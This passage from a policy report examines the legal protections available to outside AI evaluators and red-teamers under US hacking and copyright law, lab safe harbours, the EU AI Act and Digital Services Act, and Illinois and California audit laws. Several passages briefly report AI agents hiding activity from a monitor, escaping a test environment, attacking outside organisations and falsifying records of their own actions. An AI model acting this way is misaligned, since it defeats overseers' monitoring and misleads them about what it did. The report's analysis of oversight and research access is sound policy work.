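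The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties as well as civil liability. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A lab might argue that a researcher with a valid account exceeds authorised access by using the account for forbidden tests. The US Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded authorised access, because the database was open to him even though his purpose was improper.

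In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the policy does not stop a lab from suing for damages. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, also doubts that the policy covers all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, showing that a chatbot gives women worse financial advice may not count as security research, unlike showing that a user can break into another customer's account.

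When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This is the closest thing to a hacking claim that Longpre and colleagues mention from generative AI. OpenAI was defending itself against a large opponent, so the allegation is weak evidence that a lab would sue an academic over a paper, though it could still worry a newsroom's lawyers.

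### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and others wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

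The Register agreed that the research was valuable but recommended denying the petition, because section 1201 probably did not prohibit it in the first place. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Most of the district courts that had considered the question held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Hacking the login system would be different.
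- **Rate limits**, which cap how fast a user can send queries. A researcher who slows down to stay under the cap is complying with it.
- **Safeguards in the model.** A jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt. It defeats the purpose of the safeguard without disabling it, and the safeguard was never a lock that needed a key.

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, agreed with the Register, except that it thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would be circumvention. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. The Register had discounted those statements because nobody had named a specific project abandoned over section 1201.

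The Librarian adopted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Supporters of AI red teaming took the denial of an exemption fairly well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news" because the Office had stated that common techniques do not violate Section 1201. The Register worried that granting an exemption might imply that similar research outside it was illegal.

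Courts do not have to follow the Register's interpretation. It gives researchers a good argument if a lab sues them under section 1201, but it cannot help them keep their accounts. The Register concluded that the real obstacles were the companies' terms and control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption could not change.

In the current round, supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Another petition would probably be rejected too unless someone submits better evidence that section 1201 has stopped research.

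### Two promises from the lab

A safe harbour protects people from being penalised for research done in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked labs to voluntarily offer a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from account bans.

Under the legal safe harbour, the lab promises not to sue. It treats the research as authorised under the computer-access law, brings no circumvention claim, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the lab makes it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the lab makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account. It also offers independent review of research proposals, allows appeals against suspensions, and restores accounts it wrongly closed.

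Any researcher who follows the published rules qualifies for the legal protection, even without a university post or the lab's approval. This matters for journalists and for people like Southen, who might not get into a formal access programme. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances with its programmes.

The protection covers research into any flaw in the system, including outputs that the lab's usage policy bans. Ordinary security programmes cover much less. In return, the researcher tests only the systems the rules allow, reports flaws promptly, and does not disrupt the service or harm its users. She keeps details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. If she comes across private data, she stops testing, reports it and deletes her copies.

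Good faith is the most contentious part of a safe harbour. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company should not have this discretion. Good faith would be judged afterwards, if necessary in court, where the researcher would have to justify what she did.

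Suppose a journalist finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write convincing threats in the voice of a real politician. She tests it twenty times from her own account, sends the results to the lab and publishes an article three months later. Under a policy that gives the lab sole discretion to judge good faith, the lab could read the article and decide that she had acted in bad faith. Under the proposal, the lab's opinion would not be final, and she could defend herself in court by showing that she had followed the rules.

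A lab can waive only its own legal claims. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even for a red team, and no company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidelines for that kind of testing and, where appropriate, provide legal protection for it.

### What labs and legislators have done since

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it was unclear exactly what either phrase covered. Cohere permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed their findings properly, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to an article by members of the same group for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

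In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes reporting AI flaws much as researchers already report security flaws. Researchers would submit standard reports and follow common rules of engagement. Labs would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who sent them. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on another's.

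HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party does, and they can display a banner saying so on their HackerOne profile. HackerOne makes money from such programmes, but a standard text still saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each product. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour protects researchers only where a company has signed up.

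CyberScoop reported in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selected the members of its red-team network and decided which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability existed. That rule works less well for studying a model's behaviour than for finding a hole in a login page, which one successful attempt can prove, because one biased answer proves little and a researcher may need thousands. Anthropic said that it fully supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

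Both companies have also offered rewards for jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of their models. Participants had to be accepted and to sign non-disclosure agreements, so these programmes are closer to an invitation than to a safe harbour.

State legislators have mostly left researchers out of their AI bills. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the security-research project Disclose.io, examines ten frontier AI bills in seven states, four of which had become law. The bills create no liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model, such as using a chatbot to look for holes in a client's network. Disclose.io infers that the bills may lead labs to refuse more requests for help with such research, because labs must now document how they reduce the risk of cyberattacks.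 A researcher who sends a model attack prompts to test the model itself could be blocked in the same way.

Connecticut's law comes closest to helping uninvited researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds the authorisation granted, so an authorised test does not count as one. But the law does not prohibit the lab from treating such a test as misuse.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a statutory safe harbour could refer to best practices from an oversight body for AI auditors, and should protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. They add that labs could publish testing permissions and promises of non-retaliation now, without waiting for a law.

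### Would misusers pose as researchers?

The legal safe harbour offers very little to someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent and claims to be studying whether the model provides one. It covers only people who follow the rules and report what they find. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, for example, excludes research done for extortion and tells people to ask before doing anything borderline. The threat of a lawsuit was never what kept poisoners from misusing the model, and the safe harbour leaves the criminal law in place, so a court can still look at what the person did with the recipe.

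Protection from suspension is riskier because a lab's automatic systems can't easily distinguish a chemist doing research from one who intends harm when both send alarming prompts. Reviewing the case afterwards doesn't help if the model has already given the wrong person a working method. Longpre and colleagues accept that a lab may need to review an exemption in advance, or at least when it suspends someone unfairly. They suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts.

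Requiring researchers to register beforehand is the better rule for the few subjects where one answer could help someone kill many people. For research on bias, copyright or ordinary jailbreaks, it would exclude too many of the people a safe harbour is meant to protect. In those areas, the lab could suspend an account before any review, as long as someone outside the lab heard the appeal within days and the lab restored the account if the researcher had followed the rules. The body that registers researchers should also be outside the lab, or access would again depend on whom the applicant knows.

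The U.S. Copyright Office objected that running a large model costs money, and that researchers who evade usage limits could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. A safe harbour can deal with this by protecting researchers who pay the normal price and stay within reasonable limits.

### What stays closed

An invited evaluator can negotiate a safe harbour with the lab. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing it into the evaluation agreement, with a list of protected activities and an explanation of when protection ends. The same agreement can also provide internal models, documents and interviews. A safe harbour for uninvited researchers protects whatever testing they can do on the public product, but does not provide any of these.

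Limited access restricts what uninvited researchers can conclude. When a chatbot refuses a request, they often can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the question. A lab that has promised not to sue or suspend researchers can still change the model during a study without announcing it, or withdraw token probabilities it used to provide. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles vetted researchers to some internal data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines.

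An uninvited researcher also has to wait for a model's release before testing it. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so no safe harbour would have let an outsider test it.

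## What does European law give evaluators?

The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act, a 2024 law that it amended in July 2026. The act lets the European Commission send outside experts into a lab with more access than labs have given any evaluator by invitation, but no evaluator has a right to be sent. A voluntary code of practice goes further than the act on publication and retaliation, but evaluators can't enforce it. The Digital Services Act lets outside researchers start a procedure that can lead to a binding order for data, but it covers online platforms and search engines, and applies to AI chatbots only in marginal cases.

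The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Under Article 55, the labs that make these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement began with a team of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

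### The panel that can raise an alarm

In June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.

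A simple majority of members must vote for an alert (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The invented evaluator whose test agent hid its activity from a monitor could write to a panel member, who would then have to persuade 30 colleagues. The ten days before release would probably run out first.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to. One of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces it). Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they can't create a duty that isn't in its articles.

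An alert doesn't give the Commission much new power either, because it can already investigate a model's systemic risks without one. An alert mainly adds pressure to act. If 31 experts had warned about a model and the AI Office did nothing, it would have a hard time explaining why after an accident. Panel members also can't demand documents from a lab. With the support of a third of the panel, they can ask the Commission to demand them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

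The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026 and a regular meeting on 23 November. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December. The Commission was already questioning the labs involved in the summer's incidents, so an alert about them might have changed little.

### Demands for documents

The AI Office can require a lab to hand over documents and information. If the lab refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outsiders have no right to see what the lab sends.

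The AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests that included additional questions for labs whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of the subjects was how labs allow independent external testing. A lab that keeps evaluators out may therefore have to explain itself to a regulator, even though the evaluators can't demand an explanation themselves.

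The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

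These requests depend on the AI Office knowing what to ask about. Soares says that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed the incident, but the AI Act gives evaluators no right to be there.

### Experts with the Commission's authority

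The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the lab's documents are insufficient to judge whether it complies with the law, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, specifies the access that the Commission can demand. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), this includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the lab's employees have, and more. It can also make the lab switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' questions.

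OpenAI's embedded evaluators have no comparable access. But the regulation gives this access to the Commission, and the experts use it on the Commission's behalf. Experts can apply when the Commission publishes a call, and the Commission may keep a standing list to choose from. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Nobody on the list or the panel can require an evaluation or choose its subject.

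The experts must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the regulation does not entitle them to publish their own report. An expert could see a model's weights, conclude that the lab's safety case was wrong, and have to leave it to the Commission to tell the public. METR has weaker access at Anthropic but has the right to publish at least its main conclusions.

Evaluators could find it hard in practice to show that they are independent. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the lab concerned, or with any other lab, for at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert, but METR, Apollo and Transluce have all recently worked under agreements with labs, so the organisations with the most experience of frontier models may face the most questions about their independence.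 The lab can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objections clearly show that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 yet. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers, civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the rest of the "escalation ladder", starting with evaluations. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on the labs' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

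### Models that a lab never releases

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a lab places it on the market. Lawyers disagree about how this affects the AI Office's powers. The Commission told Soares that labs' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

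This matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which involved both the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and HPIM, OpenAI's internal research model. The Commission would have a fairly strong case for demanding access to Sol. If it demanded access to HPIM, OpenAI could argue that the exemption protects the model because OpenAI never planned to sell it. The Commission's reading is more convincing for a model that is headed for the market, because a lab can hardly assess the model's risks properly if it starts on release day. The argument is weaker for a model that will never be marketed, and a court may have to settle the question.

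### Who may complain

Anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act may complain under Article 85, and the authority that receives the complaint must take it into account. This right covers AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or hiring tool. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes complaints about the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55. An evaluator who finds that a lab skipped a required risk assessment therefore can't complain this way.

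The act reserves complaints about those articles for "downstream providers", meaning companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how they can complain. A complainant must give its name and explain why it qualifies. It can't force the Commission to open proceedings, but if the Commission opens them because of the complaint, the complainant has a right to be heard before the Commission closes them.

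An evaluator that offered its own tool built on the model might qualify as a downstream provider, although the law wasn't designed for that. It would also be complaining openly about a lab whose cooperation it needs. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can get access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. Environmental groups are better placed, since EU law lets some of them request a formal review of certain decisions. The AI Office handles complaints confidentially, so outsiders can't easily tell how much anyone has used these channels.

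Embedded evaluators may also be able to use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool, which is open to people "professionally connected" to a lab. EU whistleblower law protects some contractors as well as employees, and it counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. An evaluator working on a lab's premises could therefore have more protection in Europe than under the Illinois provisions, which cover employees. The evaluator would still have to show that it was reporting a suspected breach of law, and worrying test results alone may not be enough.

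### What the Code asks of a lab

Article 55 requires labs to evaluate their models but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Labs that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, make that commitment in its safety and security chapter. They agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

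Under one of the commitment's two exceptions, a lab doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk has already been found acceptable. The lab has to compare the two models' benchmark scores and check for known differences that could raise the risk. But because the lab makes the comparison itself, a faulty benchmark could wrongly exempt it from external evaluation.

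The other exception applies if a lab can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. A lab that uses this exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible when few organisations can test for a particular danger, but a lab could also fail to find anyone because it offered poor terms.

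A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office wants evaluators to be free of the lab's managerial, financial or operational influence. Publishing the scores could make it harder for a lab to choose a weak evaluator, but the lab would still be free to do so.

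### "As appropriate"

Under the Code, labs should give evaluation teams adequate access, information, time and resources. Access may include activations, gradients and other raw outputs "as appropriate", and 20 working days is only an example of adequate time. A lab could reasonably decide that a test for biological knowledge doesn't require gradients, but it could also decide that a test for deception doesn't require activations, and an evaluator who disagreed would have no one to appeal to. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that would make the wording more precise, but no lab has to adopt them.

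After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where these exist. It isn't clear how many evaluators would be adequate. The duty doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The lab publishes its criteria and chooses among the applicants, and an evaluator who meets all the criteria still isn't entitled to access.

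Evaluators who do get this access have fairly good protection on paper. The lab may not train on their tests without permission, and may not retaliate legally or technically because of their testing or what they publish. In return, evaluators must:

- avoid deliberately disrupting the service
- handle any user data they come across lawfully
- not use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
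- not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the lab's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure can't let the lab delay or block publication for more than 30 working days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. This comes close to the fixed review period that worked best for the disputed figure in METR's review of Anthropic. But the limit is part of the rules on access after release, so it doesn't clearly cover a test before release, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The non-retaliation promise doesn't clearly cover such tests either, and it protects only evaluators whom the lab has let in, not a stranger testing a chatbot from an ordinary account.

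### Signing and breaking the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories on the Commission's list in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that concerns external evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese lab was on the list.

The Code is voluntary, and a lab can meet its legal duties in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta therefore has to evaluate any model with systemic risk and reduce the risks, but it may be able to satisfy the AI Office without bringing in outside evaluators. A lab that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance and knows roughly what the office will check.

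A signatory to the Code that keeps evaluators out loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the AI Act, though keeping them out doesn't in itself breach the Act. The AI Office monitors whether labs follow the Code, and could treat the missing evaluation as evidence that the lab breached Article 55 by not assessing its risks properly. The Commission could then fine the lab, and must consider the lab's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. It can also require the lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

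None of this gives the excluded evaluator a legal claim. It did not sign the Code and can't use the complaints tool to report a breach of Article 55. It can write to the AI Office, as anyone can, but one of a few dozen staff would have to decide to follow it up.

### The order a researcher can set in motion

The Digital Services Act shows what a stronger right might look like. Article 40 lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections, or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks.

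Suppose a university team wants to know whether a social network's recommendations push depressed teenagers towards videos about self-harm. The team applies for specific data to the digital services coordinator, the national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. It can also apply through the coordinator in its own country, which makes a first assessment. The researchers must:

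- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure
- show that they need the data they request
- promise to publish their results free of charge.

A non-profit evaluator whose main purpose is research could probably qualify, while a commercial audit firm could not.

If the coordinator approves, it grants the team vetted status for that project and orders the platform to provide the data by a deadline. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously weaken the service's security or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Its request must propose an alternative, such as less sensitive data that would answer the same question. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. If the platform still refuses,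 the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

A vetted researcher has a claim in Hohfeld's sense once the coordinator has issued the order, but only an opportunity to apply before then. The platform doesn't choose the researcher and can't turn the request down simply because the data are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept much more control over what METR publishes.

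### A slow start, and few chatbots

The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a set of supplementary rules it adopted in July 2025. Researchers have been able to apply through a shared online portal since 29 October 2025. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold to give researchers some idea of what to request. A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision on changes to a data request can ask for mediation.

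The coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so one national regulator handles a large share of the work. A team that applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and the platform would then have had 15 days to ask for changes. That pace may suit a study of teenagers' feeds over several years, but it would be too slow for an evaluator with a concern about a model due for release in ten days. It might have been fast enough for the questions about training that METR had to leave out of the Hugging Face inquiry.

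The best-known enforcement has concerned a simpler right to data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers can request these data directly from the platform without a coordinator's order, and they need not belong to a research organisation. In October 2025, the Commission told Meta and TikTok that they seemed to be making this access too difficult. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing such access. These cases show that the Commission will act when platforms obstruct researchers, but they are weaker evidence that the vetted procedure can make an unwilling company hand over internal data.

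The law covers some chatbots indirectly. X is a designated platform, so a vetted researcher could plausibly request data on how its built-in chatbot, Grok, spreads illegal images there. The same applies to AI answers in Google Search. But PPC Land's August 2026 examples of designated services include no stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. However, the duty to share data begins only after the Commission designates a service. Even then, researchers would get data relevant to risks from the search service, but would have no general right to test an unreleased model or examine its weights.

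The table lists who holds what under each provision. "Remedy" means what can happen if someone fails in the duty.

| Provision | Holder | Duty | Enforcer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, qualified alert | Scientific panel, by majority vote | None to investigate; the Commission may act | None | None for the panel if the Commission does nothing |
| AI Act, document requests | Commission; the panel can ask it to act | Lab supplies the information | Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
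| AI Act, expert evaluation | Commission; experts serve by appointment | Lab gives the access demanded | Commission | Same maximum fine |
| AI Act, general complaint | Anyone, but not about duties on models | Authority takes the complaint into account | AI Office or national authority | No guaranteed action |
| AI Act, complaint about a model | Companies that build on the model | Commission examines it, and hears the complainant before closing any case it opened as a result | Commission | Possible fine for the lab |
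| Code, external evaluation | No individual evaluator | Signatory finds qualified evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office, through Article 55 | Possible action against the lab; nothing for the evaluator |
| Code, free access and non-retaliation | Evaluators the lab selects, without a claim they can enforce | Signatory gives access after release and does not punish testing or publication | AI Office, through Article 55 | Same as for external evaluation |
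| Digital Services Act, vetted access | Vetted researcher, once the coordinator has issued an order | Platform supplies the data or proposes an alternative on listed grounds | National coordinator issues the order; Commission enforces it | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |

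## What do American laws and pledges give evaluators?

So far, only Illinois requires frontier labs to let an outside auditor check how they manage catastrophic risk. The audits start in 2028, and each lab picks its own auditor. California makes labs publish their safety plans and has begun to regulate AI auditors, but no lab there has to hire one. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors, but they face no legal penalty if they don't. Congress has three stronger proposals before it and has passed none.

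### Safety plans that may mention outsiders

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act follow one template. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, and DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit provisions. The Illinois wording is therefore a fairly good guide to the other two.

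The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its strictest duties on labs that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These labs must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

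The framework must describe the lab's approach to using third parties to assess these risks and its safeguards. When the lab releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither provision requires the lab to involve third parties, so a lab that does all its own testing could probably comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the older laws as requiring developers to assess and disclose their own handling of risk.

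A promise in the framework still has some legal force. If a lab writes that outsiders will test every major model and then skips one, Illinois can fine it for breaking its own framework. The lab can avoid this by changing the framework, but it has to publish the change with a justification within 30 days. This helps evaluators at labs that have already made generous promises, but it gives other labs a reason to promise little.

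The definition of "deploying" a model also makes early testing easier. It excludes giving outsiders access mainly for research or evaluation, so a lab can give an evaluator access without first publishing the report that a release requires.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

All three laws require labs to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The Illinois act lists four kinds of incident:

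- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

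OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to California under a definition like this one. No injuries are known, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because some agents falsified records of their own actions during a test that was meant to measure hacking ability, not provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that a few small falsifications did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and it would be the first to judge whether they did.

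Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents. An evaluator could use this channel if its contract allowed it to share what it knew. The state must review reports from labs but only "may" review reports from anyone else. Incident reports from labs are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's yearly summaries, due from 2029, will be anonymised. So an evaluator that suspected a lab had failed to report something would have no way to check.

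### What an Illinois auditor can see

The auditor in Illinois gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the act. As written, this is a broader right to documents than any evaluator has obtained by a lab's invitation. But the lab can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

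It isn't clear whether "materials" include the model. An auditor who wanted to fine-tune a model, or even send it queries, would have to argue that the audit reasonably required it. That would often be difficult, because the auditor's job is to check whether the lab has complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. If a lab writes a weak framework and follows it carefully, the auditor can point out weak internal controls but may still have to report that the lab complied.

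The same section forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which may give an ambitious auditor grounds to ask for more access. If a lab announced that its new model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, an auditor could reasonably say that it can't check that statement without seeing the test results and perhaps running some tests of its own.

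The auditor must report whether the lab substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the lab's internal controls. The report must also set out the auditor's method and the kind of information the auditor saw, so readers should be able to tell if it is based on little evidence.

To protect the auditor's independence, the act requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, bars the auditor and the lab from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the lab from making payment depend on the result. The lab can still choose a different auditor the following year.

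### A slow alarm in 2028

A hypothetical audit shows how these provisions would work together. In its framework, a lab promises that staff will read every alert from its AI agent monitoring system within 24 hours. In spring 2028, the lab hires an auditor, who asks for the alert log. The lab has to provide the log because nobody could check the promise without it, but it makes the auditor read it in a locked room without taking copies. The auditor finds that staff took nine days on average to read an alert.

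This is a material deviation, so it goes into the report, with the lab's explanation and any advice from the auditor. The lab then has 30 days to publish the report with "appropriate redactions". It could redact the nine days on the ground that attackers could learn how slowly it reacts. In the published version, the lab would have to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

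The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the same redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but even then the lab may keep its redactions. This is a weakness, because a regulator who can't see the full report mostly has to trust that the lab hasn't redacted too much. The lab must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so a court might eventually see it.

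The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor could publish its own version only if its contract with the lab allowed it, and it could not delay the lab's next release.

The act is less clear about what happens if the lab refuses to hand over the log. Its list of finable violations includes failing to have an audit performed "as required", but not denying the auditor access. The attorney general would probably argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the act requires. That argument seems sound, but the auditor could not sue on its own.

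### How California will designate auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation". The idea comes from Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill.

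The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria and an application procedure for verification organisations by January 2028. An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. A verification organisation can take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

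The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor cybersecurity. For all these rules it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the labs will help write the criteria for their own auditors. Their engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they also have an interest in what the criteria say.

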